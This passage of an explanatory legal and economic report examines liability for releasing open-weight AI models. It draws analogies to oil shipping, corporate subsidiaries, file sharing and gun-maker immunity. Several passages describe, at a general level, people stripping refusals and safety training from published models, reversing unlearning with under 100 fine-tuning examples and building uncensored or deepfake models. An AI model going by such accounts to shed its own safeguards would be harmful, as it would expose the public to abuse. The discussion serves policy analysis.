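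A plaintiff who got past section 230 would still have to prove that the host was careless, and the host's own rules might help. Hugging Face prohibits content that depicts people without their consent, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models on the site, many with a real person's name in the title. Civitai had done much better at enforcing its rule against realistic depictions of minors. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery, and the researchers found no models that broke the rule. A jury could conclude that hosts can find prohibited models when they try.

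Pressure on hosts can work without a damages award. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai banned models depicting real people in May 2025, citing payment processors and new legislation. A site that can't accept cards loses income at once, whereas a lawsuit may take years. Civitai's earlier rule against sexual depictions of real people had been less effective. The Stanford and Indiana researchers studied requests from before the ban and found that the site still sold files designed for deepfake pornography.

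Removing files has limited effect once people have copied them. One account that published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models persist elsewhere. However, the firm also found that the number of new applications increased with how easily developers could install the models, rather than with the number of uploads. Liability for hosts might therefore discourage people who want something that works immediately. It would do little about the hospital's attacker, who needs only one copy and may be willing to search for a day to find it.

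### What a careful releaser can do about modification

Since victims can rarely recover from modifiers, and hosts have strong defences, much depends on what the law can reasonably require of the releaser. Researchers have tried to make models resist tampering, for example by training them to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but so far a determined modifier can easily undo this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who reversed such methods by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples, and calls the available protections for open-weight models immature.

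Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to last longer, because a modifier then has to teach the model something it never learned. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. They think filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and does much less to prevent simple behaviour such as using offensive language or answering requests that the model should refuse.

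A releaser can therefore do more to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of a model than to stop someone from publishing an uncensored chatbot. Sexual images are a difficult case because Stability AI's experience suggests that filtering reduced them, but a modifier who can teach an image model a new face from 20 pictures may be able to teach it other things almost as easily.

This research also affects what counts as reasonable care. If a model would be too dangerous without its refusals, a tamper-resistance method that fails after 100 examples is not enough. But a releaser that filtered its data and tested the unprotected model would have a good answer to the claim that it should have prevented every modification, because nobody knows how to do that.

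Williams and colleagues reach a similar position on regulation. They expect that governments will have to make the original developers reduce the risks from later modifications, because modifiers are too numerous and varied for direct regulation to work well. They also warn that this could make developers too restrictive. Developers of open-weight models might then decide not to publish their weights at all.

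How much precaution is reasonable also depends on how much harm modifications cause. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse images, so the harm from these models as a group is well established. But few verified cases trace an injury to a particular modification, and the Oxford study counts models and downloads rather than victims. The evidence is even thinner for language models, since 10a Labs classed its 411 malicious applications by their apparent purpose and did not establish whether any had injured anyone.

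A defender of open release could reasonably say that many of these files do little damage. A critic could reply that we should expect few documented cases of harm, because the tools run on private computers and the victims see only the finished image. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty favours the releaser, which pays no damages for an injury that no one can trace to its model.

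## Hazardous industries that moved risk to firms too poor to pay

Most people who strip the safeguards from a published model probably have little money. But a rich company can also arrange for a poor one to carry its risks. A manufacturer can close a dangerous workshop and buy the same parts from a small contractor that would go bankrupt if it had to pay for a serious accident. Economists call this divestiture. If heavier liability has pushed industrial companies to divest hazardous work, it might also push AI developers to give up control of dangerous models. Three studies of how companies responded to changes in liability had mixed results.

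### Small firms in dangerous sectors

A worker who breathes in a carcinogen may fall ill twenty years later. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) argues that companies have an especially strong reason to divest from such hazards, because the damages are large and the long delay gives companies many ways to avoid paying. A company can hand the work to a small firm that may no longer exist when the first victims sue.

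Ringleb and Wiggins argue that changes to liability rules in the early 1970s strengthened this incentive. Using a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked these changes to the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They estimated that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20%.

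That is a very large effect, and the evidence for it is indirect. A count of new firms does not show that large companies handed them hazardous work, or that the new firms were too poor to pay damages. Other changes in the same years could have had a similar effect. For example, Congress created a federal workplace-safety agency in 1970, and if its inspectors seldom visited small workplaces, companies had a second reason to move dangerous jobs there.

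### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the liability of ships' owners and operators and let states add their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on liability. Shipowners warned that responsible carriers would leave American waters and that companies with rusty ships and no money would replace them.

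Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the large oil companies instead carried more of their oil themselves. He used Army Corps of Engineers records of crude oil shipped by water within the United States from 1982 to 1996. The share carried by about 20 of the largest oil companies rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and was 66.7% in 1996. Pipelines carried about as much oil as before, so a shift to pipelines does not explain the change. In Britain, where the law had not changed, the large companies' tanker shipments rose 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year. In the United States they rose 114% and stayed high.

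Brooks explains this with a numerical example. If his amounts are in thousands of dollars, an accident does $1 million of damage, and a contractor owns only $500,000. Careful work costs $10,000 and carries a 1% chance of an accident, while careless work costs $2,000 and carries a 2% chance. The oil company would work carefully because it would have to pay the full damages, but the contractor would be careless because it can lose only what it owns. If courts never make the oil company pay for the contractor's accidents, the two firms together expect to earn $7,000 more when the contractor does the job. The table shows how this gain changes if a court might make the oil company pay whatever the contractor cannot.

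| Chance that the oil company must pay the rest | Gain from outsourcing if an accident costs $1 million | Gain if it costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 80% | −$1,000 | −$7,000 |

Brooks concludes that if there is any chance that courts will make the oil company pay for its contractor's accidents, heavier damages alone lead to less outsourcing. With his own figures, this holds only when the chance is above 50%. The contractor's carelessness doubles the risk of an accident, so if courts make the oil company pay less than half the time, heavier damages add less to its expected costs when it outsources than when it does the work itself. When the chance is 10%, doubling the damages makes outsourcing more attractive.

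The shipping figures have problems too. The president signed the act in August 1990, yet the large companies' share more than doubled for the whole of that year. Their share of American tanker capacity hardly moved until 1993. Companies can operate ships they do not own, which may explain the difference, but a change in how operators were recorded could also produce such a sudden jump. Brooks checked the 20 largest operators of 1990 and found that they carried 76% of the oil that year and 38% the year before. He took those numbers from the same records, so the check cannot rule out a recording change.

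Brooks also counted subsidiaries as part of the oil companies that owned them. After the act, many of the oil companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often under names that did not reveal the parent. Exxon's became Sea-River, although Exxon denied trying to avoid liability. Some of the shipping that Brooks records as in-house may therefore have been in subsidiaries meant to protect their parents. Other oil companies, including Ashland and Marathon, sold tanker businesses. The study is good evidence against a general shift to independent carriers, but it does not show that oil companies stopped trying to limit their liability.

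### Pollution by subsidiaries after *Bestfoods*

A parent company normally does not have to pay its subsidiary's debts. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleanup, and for years appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. Others required the government to prove that the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that a parent now pays only if it has abused the corporate form or has itself run the polluting operations.

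The ruling removed a risk for parents in some regions and changed little for those in others. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the decision, using the plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, which covered 6,953 parent companies. Where parents had gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9%. These plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, and their output did not increase.

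Several details fit the idea that parent companies cared less once they could no longer be made to pay. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, and Akey and Appel found none at plants without a parent company. Subsidiaries in the affected regions also became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, from an average of 4.3%.

But the main estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. About 85% of the observations record no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) show in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that this common practice can even give an estimate the wrong sign. When they reran one of the main calculations on the same data with Poisson regression, which can handle zeros, the estimate changed from 0.047 to −0.050.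 The new estimate has a standard error of 0.138, so it is compatible with a fall in pollution, no change, or an increase larger than the one Akey and Appel reported.

Poisson regression may not settle the question either. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) shows that other methods can be much more accurate when data contain many zeros and vary unevenly, though it did not rerun this study. The finding about production processes is more reliable because it concerns whether a plant made a change at all and does not use the disputed logarithm. It is therefore reasonable to believe that protected parent companies spent less on prevention, but much less certain that the ground became more polluted.

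### Reaching the parent, the cargo owner and the lender

One legal response to divestiture is to make a richer party pay. After 1990, several states extended liability for oil spills to cargo owners. In Florida, the cargo owner must pay any cleanup costs that the ship's owner or operator has not paid, unless the ship met the state's financial security rules. Companies soon looked for ways around such laws. Brooks cites a report of an entrepreneur who offered to buy refiners' oil and own it until it reached the refinery, taking on the liability for 10 cents a barrel. A New York court made such schemes riskier in 1993, when it held that a broker could be strictly liable for a spill even though it had neither owned nor delivered the oil.

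Courts have been less willing to make a company pay merely because it hired a contractor with no money. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed such liability in 1977 but reversed its position in 1993. A company can still be liable if it kept control of the work or chose an incompetent contractor.

Lenders are another possible source of money. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court said a lender could be liable under the Superfund law if it was involved enough in a borrower's management to influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste. Banks objected, and in 1996 Congress protected lenders that do not actually take part in management. Lender liability gives a bank a reason to inspect a factory before financing it. But a bank that might have to pay for a cleanup will also charge more for the loan, which leaves the borrower with less to lose and so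 less reason to be careful.

The evidence that extended liability works is suggestive at best. The oil companies had always faced some risk of paying for their carriers' spills, and Brooks thinks this is why they kept the work when damages rose. But he concedes that the amount of liability and its reach increased together, so he cannot say how much each contributed.

### Compulsory insurance and proof of financial responsibility

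The law can also bar a company from hazardous work until it shows that it can pay for the harm it might cause. Before 1990, tanker operators generally had to show that they could cover at least $250,000. The Oil Pollution Act raised this to $10 million or $1,200 per registered ton, whichever was more. Most tanker owners prove they can pay through mutual insurance clubs. The clubs threatened not to insure ships on American routes, but most independent carriers stayed. The extra insurance charge would have raised refiners' costs of acquiring oil by only about 2%.

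The requirement had less effect at first because the old certificates remained valid until late 1994 or later. Owners also discovered that changing a ship's operator let them apply for another three years under the old rules. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 applications a month, but it received 615 in December 1994.

Better evidence comes from Texas, which in 2001 made oil and gas drillers buy cover for environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared small drillers with large ones before and after the rule. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially, while those of large firms, which could already pay, hardly changed. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record, and the small drillers with the worst records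 left the business. Most of the production that small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better records. The rule therefore reversed some of the shift towards judgment-proof firms that liability encourages.

Oil companies must plug wells that stop producing to keep them from polluting groundwater and leaking methane. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas, California, Colorado and Pennsylvania and found that companies often sell low-revenue wells to firms that earn less than they do. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

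Avoiding the plugging bill is a more plausible motive than keeping old wells producing for longer, which a small firm with low costs can do, because these wells had already stopped producing. The innocent motive may still be part of the explanation. Governments also often demand far too little money in advance. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that state-required bonds were below the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of 13 states. On federal land, Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* puts the average cover in 2023 at $3,873 a well, against an estimated cleanup cost of $71,000. Even in Texas, the bill for abandoned wells had reached $202 million by May 2026, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026).

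### What a developer keeps after giving a model away

An oil company that hires an independent tanker moves the risk to the tanker's owner but still sells the oil and keeps most of the profit. A developer that publishes its weights for free, however, gives away what it was selling, and anyone may then sell access to the same model at a lower price.

The more a developer earns from selling access, the less likely it is to switch to publishing the weights. In the earlier example of an attack on a payments network, publishing saved a rich developer $20 million. If that developer earned $100 million from selling access, switching would be profitable only if it kept more than 80% of its income from the model. If it earned $5 billion, it would have to keep more than 99.6%. Extra sales of chips or cloud computing, or a licence that charges large resellers, like the one for Kimi K3, could replace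 some of the lost income.

A closed developer that wanted to imitate the chemical or oil companies could put its riskiest service into a subsidiary with few assets, license the model to the subsidiary and collect the fees while keeping the weights secret. This would be more profitable than publishing the weights, and it is closer than open release to what the three industrial studies describe. It would protect the developer only partly, because a victim could still sue the developer for its own carelessness in training and testing the model.

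The nearest open-weight equivalent is a small laboratory with rich backers. The laboratory gains a reputation by publishing a dangerous model, its shares rise in value, and the backers profit without having to pay damages if someone uses the model in an attack. Under a rule like the one in *Bestfoods*, a victim could recover damages from the backers only if the backers had abused the corporate form or made the dangerous decisions themselves.

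Larger awards would not necessarily discourage such a release. As in Brooks's example, their effect depends on how likely the harm is and how often courts make the company pay. If open release makes an attack twice as likely but courts hold releasers liable only a fifth as often as closed developers, larger awards increase the advantage of publishing. With the attack risk doubled, larger awards reduce that advantage only if courts hold releasers liable more than half as often as closed developers.

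Requiring proof of financial responsibility before release would deal with small laboratories more directly, but it would be harder to enforce than the rules for tankers and wells. A port can turn away a ship without a certificate, and Texas can refuse to license a driller, but a laboratory abroad can publish weights without entering American territory. Even if a large hosting site demanded proof of insurance, the laboratory could post the weights elsewhere. The coverage would also have to last as long as people used copies of the model, possibly many years after the laboratory had closed.

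## File sharing after Napster: services redesigned to escape liability

The companies that distributed file-sharing software after Napster kept their product but redesigned it so that they could no longer control what people did with it. Publishing a model's weights is closer to this than to what an oil company does with its tankers, which it has to hand to someone else to escape liability for them.

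Napster appeared in June 1999 and let people copy music from one another's computers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described how it worked in *A&M Records v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). The songs stayed on users' computers, but each user's program sent Napster a list of them. Napster's servers combined the lists into an index, searched it on request and sent the searcher's computer the song's location. The searcher's computer then copied the song directly from the other user's computer.

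Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. At the time, a company could be liable for other people's copying if it knew about it and materially contributed to it (contributory infringement), or if it profited from copying that it had the right and ability to stop (vicarious infringement). Napster's index helped the record companies prove both kinds of infringement. They had notified Napster of thousands of infringing files, so the court could find that it had "actual knowledge that specific infringing material is available" (quoted in the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*). Napster could also have blocked the users who offered those files. It lost the appeal in 2001 and went bankrupt.

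### Removing the index

Gnutella, which two programmers at an AOL subsidiary released in March 2000, had no central index. A user's computer sent a search request to a few others, which passed it on to their neighbours. This made Gnutella hard to sue but also unreliable. When thousands of Napster users tried Gnutella in July 2000, after a court ordered Napster to stop the infringement, the network crashed and was unusable for more than a month. Nearly 70% of Gnutella's users shared no files, and no one could force them to share.

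FastTrack, the technology behind the programs Kazaa and Grokster, turned users' faster computers into temporary indexes, so searches worked well without a central index. By late 2001 it had two to four million users online at any time.

Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, compares the programmers who made these changes to tax lawyers. They looked for conduct that the law aimed to prevent but its rules didn't cover, and redesigned what people did to fit that gap. Wu gives the example of a driver who would gain $50 by speeding but could face a $500 fine. If the chance of a fine is above 10%, the driver obeys the limit. A perfect radar detector for $40 makes speeding worthwhile again. A $100,000 campaign to repeal the limit wouldn't be worthwhile for one driver, but it would cost 100,000 drivers only $1 each if they could organise. Wu therefore expects organised groups to try to change laws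 they dislike, and scattered groups such as music fans to look for ways around them.

The threat of liability probably changed the design of file-sharing services, though it was not the only influence. Gnutella appeared four months before any court ruled against Napster, but record companies had already sued Napster by then. A network without central servers is also cheaper to run, but that does not explain why Gnutella's designers accepted crashes and selfish users that a central index would have helped prevent. Gene Kan, a Gnutella developer, wrote that programmers were learning about the legal consequences of their inventions from the industry's lawsuits, and that Gnutella now looked like a much better idea than Napster. Some companies also relied on the older method of moving abroad to escape the law. Kazaa's parent company incorporated in Vanuatu, and Grokster kept its servers on the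 Caribbean island of Nevis.

Wu doubts that redesigning a service to escape liability would work against many other laws. Copyright was vulnerable because its owners had long relied on suing a few publishers and manufacturers, and because few people thought that copying at home was wrong. In a survey from 2000, 78% of people who downloaded music did not consider it stealing. Hardly anyone would excuse an attack on a hospital in the same way. But an attacker with a downloaded model does not need millions of willing participants, as file sharing did.

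### Grokster and the inducement rule

In October 2001, record and film companies sued the businesses behind the file-sharing programs Grokster, Kazaa and Morpheus. Kazaa's original operator, by then a shell without relevant assets, did not defend itself. Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed Morpheus, contested the suit and won in the trial court in 2003 and the appeals court in 2004.

Both courts relied on a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because people could use them lawfully. The appeals court read that case to mean that a company distributing a product with substantial lawful uses was liable only if it knew of specific infringements at a time when it could act on them. Grokster and StreamCast won on every point that had defeated Napster. They had no index, so they lacked that knowledge. They did not materially contribute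 to the copying, since users found and exchanged the files themselves, and they could not supervise those users. The trial judge found that if either company closed, people could keep sharing files with little or no interruption.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, which lawyers call inducement. The plaintiff has to prove that purpose from what the distributor said or did, and showing that the distributor knew many customers would infringe is not enough.

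StreamCast's plans and internal messages were evidence of its intent. It planned advertisements aimed at Napster's users, and its chief technology officer wrote of one launch, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued." Both StreamCast and Grokster helped users who wrote to ask about playing copyrighted films. Both earned more from advertising as people copied more, and neither tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court treated the lack of filters as further evidence of intent, but added that failing to filter could not by itself make a company liable if its product had substantial lawful uses.

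Grokster shut down later that year, and the trial court found that StreamCast had induced infringement. Seltzer, in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, asks whether the move to decentralised designs was "nefarious" inducement or "sensible risk management." Under the Court's rule it can be either, depending on the other evidence. A company could escape liability by removing its index, as long as it didn't seek out users who infringed. A releaser of weights could avoid inducement just as easily, by not promoting its model for criminal use.

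### Why BitTorrent was harder to sue

BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, is a protocol, a set of rules by which computers exchange data. It splits a large file into pieces, and people who have downloaded some pieces send them on to others. The original publisher does not have to send every copy, so the design has an obvious purpose apart from avoiding lawsuits. Anyone can write a program that follows the rules. No single company runs the network, and a court order against one developer does not bind the others. Cohen also had not built a business on promises of free music.

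The BitTorrent protocol has no search function, so people found films and songs through websites, and the film studios sued the websites. In 2013 an appeals court held that the operator of isoHunt, one of these sites, had induced infringement, and he agreed to close it. BitTorrent remained in use, and The Pirate Bay stayed online even after a Swedish court convicted the people behind it in 2009.

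Companies that built programs on open protocols could still be held liable. LimeWire ran on Gnutella, and when Wu was writing, nobody had sued Gnutella's developers. In 2010 a court found that LimeWire's owner had induced infringement and ordered the company to disable the program's sharing functions. LimeWire's code was open, and within weeks anonymous programmers had published a version without the parts that let the company control it. People do much the same thing when they modify a published model so that it no longer refuses requests.

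### Suing the users

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, began suing people who shared music. When Grokster won in the appeals court in 2004, the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, expected the record companies to shift further from suing software distributors to suing users. By the end of 2008 the RIAA had sued roughly 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. The RIAA often knew only a user's internet address, so it had to start by suing an unnamed person. Someone harmed by an open-weight model that was modified under a pseudonym might have to do the same today.

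The suits seem to have reduced file sharing at first. Justice Stephen Breyer's separate opinion in *Grokster* cites Pew Internet Project surveys in which the number of Americans who said they downloaded music or other files fell from about 35 million to 23 million in the year after the first suits. Among those who continued, 38% said they were downloading less because of the suits. The true fall may have been smaller, since people might not admit to a telephone interviewer that they were doing something others were being sued for. Researchers who tracked the actual behaviour of more than 2,000 file sharers also found less sharing after the legal threats, but plenty of music remained available.

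Even a campaign of this size posed little risk to most users. If the RIAA sued 7,000 of 23 million users a year and each defendant paid $4,000, the expected cost per user would be about $1.20 a year, roughly the price of one song. The risk was greater for people who shared large collections, because the RIAA concentrated on them.

High damages did not solve the problem. Copyright owners can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who refused to settle, to pay $1.92 million for 24 songs. An appeals court eventually set the amount at $222,000, which she said she could not pay.

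The campaign also cost more than it earned. A lawyer for the record company Sony BMG testified in 2007 that the campaign had lost money. According to press reports on the RIAA's tax return for 2008, the RIAA paid its lawyers more than $16 million that year and recovered about $391,000, although some of the fees were for other cases. The suits were also unpopular, partly because an early defendant was a 12-year-old girl. In December 2008 the RIAA said it would stop filing suits on this scale and would instead ask internet providers to warn their customers. The warning scheme began in 2013 and ended in 2017.

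### Did licensed services do more?

Legal music was becoming cheaper and easier to buy during the same years. Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003, and other shops were soon selling songs for less than a dollar. Surveys that Breyer cites found that the share of music and video downloaders who had used paid services rose from 24% to 43% in a year, while the share using free file-sharing services fell from 58% to 41%. But the RIAA was suing thousands of people at the time, so these figures don't show how much of the change was due to the shops and how much to the lawsuits.

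A dispute between Apple and the television network NBC gives better evidence, though about television instead of music. NBC's programmes disappeared from iTunes in December 2007. Brett Danaher and colleagues compared them with other networks' programmes and found that the withdrawal increased piracy of NBC's programmes by about 11%. The law and the risk of a lawsuit had not changed, so piracy most likely rose because people could no longer buy the programmes on iTunes.

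Closing file-sharing companies also helped reduce music piracy. The research firm NPD reported that the share of American internet users who got music from file-sharing networks fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010, just after the order against LimeWire, but it is unclear how much of the fall came from the order. Subscription services such as Spotify, which reached the United States in 2011, offered most popular music for a monthly fee or free with advertisements. They probably did more to reduce piracy in the long run than the suits against users, because they gave people a lasting reason to stop. The suits against companies may have made these legal services more attractive by making file-sharing services harder to find and use.

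### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

Record companies next tried to make internet providers responsible. In 2018 they sued Cox Communications, some of whose subscribers were copying music through BitTorrent and similar systems. Cox had received repeated notices about particular subscribers but kept many of them connected. In 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion for the copying of more than 10,000 works, according to *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits (Correct)* (Stohr, 2026). An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement.

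On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the defendant induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or provided a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Continuing to serve a customer the company knows is infringing is no longer enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had closed off other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, without good reason.

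*Cox* weakens the incentive to build services like Gnutella, which had no central index. Napster was liable for contributory infringement because it knew about particular infringing files and failed to block them, and *Cox* rejects that theory. A company that kept an index today would still risk vicarious liability, which the Court did not review, if it profited directly from copying that it could stop. But it would gain less by avoiding knowledge of what its users copy. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI companies will also be harder to sue over users who generate infringing material. A closed developer therefore has less reason than before to publish its weights as protection against copyright suits over users' conduct.

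### Negligence for physical harm

These rules would not decide the hospital's suit against a releaser. A copyright owner who sues a software company seeks to hold it liable for its users' copying. The Copyright Act does not spell out this kind of liability, and the Court is reluctant to extend that liability. The hospital instead accuses the releaser of its own carelessness under state law, and state courts do not have to follow a decision about federal copyright law.

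The same facts can therefore have different effects in copyright and negligence. A software company is not liable in copyright merely because it knows that people will infringe, but a releaser's knowledge that people will use its model to attack hospitals helps to prove that it should have taken more care. Failing to install filters cannot by itself establish copyright liability if a product has substantial lawful uses, whereas in negligence the failure to take a precaution can be the carelessness that the plaintiff has to prove.

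Grokster's redesign would also protect a releaser less well. Removing the index took away the knowledge and control that copyright liability required, but a jury in a negligence case could decide that giving up control of a dangerous model was itself careless. The releaser could still argue that it owed the hospital no duty. A judge might be receptive because, as the Court reasoned in the Sony case, liability for other people's misuse can discourage useful technology.

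### Why weights are a different problem

Like a file-sharing network without an index, a published model has no central server to shut down. But file-sharing programs were much easier to replace than a frontier model is. About 58 appeared between 1999 and 2002, and Wu suggests that a student who spent $500 a year on music might have found it worthwhile to write one. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few identifiable firms can do it. If a court or regulator stopped one of these firms before it published a model, a student could not quickly produce a replacement.

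Once a model's weights are published, legal action can do less to limit its use than the record companies' lawsuits could do to limit file sharing. A file-sharing network gets worse as users leave, so when the record companies scared off the people with the largest collections, everyone else had less to download. A downloaded model works just as well when other people stop using it. It will fall behind newer models, but it can still break into unpatched systems.

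Wu's theory also gives a reason to doubt that large developers will publish weights to avoid liability. They are few, rich and well organised, so they can try to change the law instead. The people most likely to avoid the law are those who modify the models, who are as scattered as the music fans were. The victims are scattered too. Patients injured in an attack on a hospital have no organisation like the RIAA, which had a budget of $44 million in 2001, and the record companies went on suing for another quarter of a century.

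Wu's *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (2017) is more sympathetic to some of this avoidance because it can expose obsolete laws. Wu argues that the authorities should usually enforce the old law anyway, so that the public can decide whether its aims still matter. In music, part of the answer was to sell people the songs they had been downloading for free. Closed developers could similarly keep ordinary users from moving to open models by offering better and cheaper services, provided that liability did not make those services too restrictive. This would not work for someone who wants to attack a hospital, because closed developers are supposed to refuse such requests.

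## Immunity for gun manufacturers and proposed shields for AI developers

AI developers that fear lawsuits can ask legislators for protection instead of publishing their weights. Congress gave American gun manufacturers such protection in 2005, and legislators have since proposed narrower versions for AI developers.

### The city lawsuits and the 2005 Act

Chicago sued gun manufacturers in 1998 over the cost of shootings, and other cities, including New Orleans and Los Angeles, also sued. New York City sued in 2000, alleging that manufacturers and wholesalers were causing a public nuisance by knowingly supplying the illegal market, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025).

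Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars civil suits against gun manufacturers, sellers and their trade associations over harm from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It also required courts to dismiss such suits that were already pending. The defendants in New York's case asked for dismissal the day the Act became law, and won on appeal in 2008.

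The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, protects gun manufacturers, importers and dealers only if they hold a federal licence. A hobbyist who publishes files for printing guns would not normally have one. Ammunition sellers do not need a licence to be protected, but they must be in the business of selling ammunition.

The Act has six exceptions. Victims can sue someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in certain crimes. They can also sue a seller for negligence per se (carelessness shown by breaking a safety law) or negligent entrustment (supplying a gun to someone the seller should know is likely to misuse it). Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty, and the Attorney General can enforce federal gun laws. People can also sue over defective guns, but if firing the gun was a crime, the Act treats that crime as the only proximate cause of the injury.

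A similar law for AI would probably defeat the hospital's suit in the earlier example. Ordinarily, a company that carelessly failed to guard against a crime can still be liable when the crime occurs, but the 2005 Act reverses that rule for defective guns. Negligent entrustment would not help the hospital either, because someone who publishes weights for everyone does not know who will download them.

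The most important exception, which lawyers call the predicate exception, covers a manufacturer or seller that "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. The Act's examples are falsifying sales records and helping to sell a gun to someone who may not legally own one. Everytown Law's *IV. Predicate Exception*, a guide from a gun-control group, compares the exceptions to keys that unlock the courthouse door, but the victim still needs a valid claim under some other law.

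### Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson

Mexico tried to use this exception against seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. A trial court in Massachusetts dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico.

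In an opinion reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an accomplice must want to bring about the crime and act to make it succeed. A merchant who sells goods on the open market does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse them. A company that fails to stop a crime is rarely an accomplice either, unless it had a separate duty to act.

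Kagan compared two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, about 300 times the amount of the drug an average doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Court upheld its conviction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack sued social media companies for failing to remove accounts linked to the Islamic State. They lost because the companies had treated the group's supporters like their billion other users.

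Mexico's case was closer to *Twitter*. Mexico said the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were breaking the law, but also that they sold to all dealers on the same terms. The manufacturers actually sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico did not name the dealers at fault or show that the manufacturers knew who they were. Mexico also objected to military-style rifles and to guns with Spanish names that the cartels coveted. Kagan answered that many law-abiding people buy these guns too. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and could have done more to stop them, but held that this did not make the manufacturers accomplices.

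Someone suing an ordinary releaser of weights for aiding and abetting would face the same difficulty, because the releaser offers the model to everyone on the same terms and usually knows nothing about a particular attacker. The releaser would face a greater risk of liability if it advertised the model on criminal forums or helped a known criminal run it.

But Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because the 2005 Act barred an ordinary negligence claim. No such law protects AI developers, so the hospital can argue that the releaser was careless without showing that it wanted the attack. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the result, also based her reasoning on the gun law. She said that Mexico had identified no particular statutory violations, and left open whether the same business practices could create liability in other contexts.

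Justice Clarence Thomas suggested a narrower reading of the exception, under which a court might first have to find the manufacturer guilty or liable for the violation in a separate case. A victim would then often depend on a prosecutor to act.

### How states have used the exception

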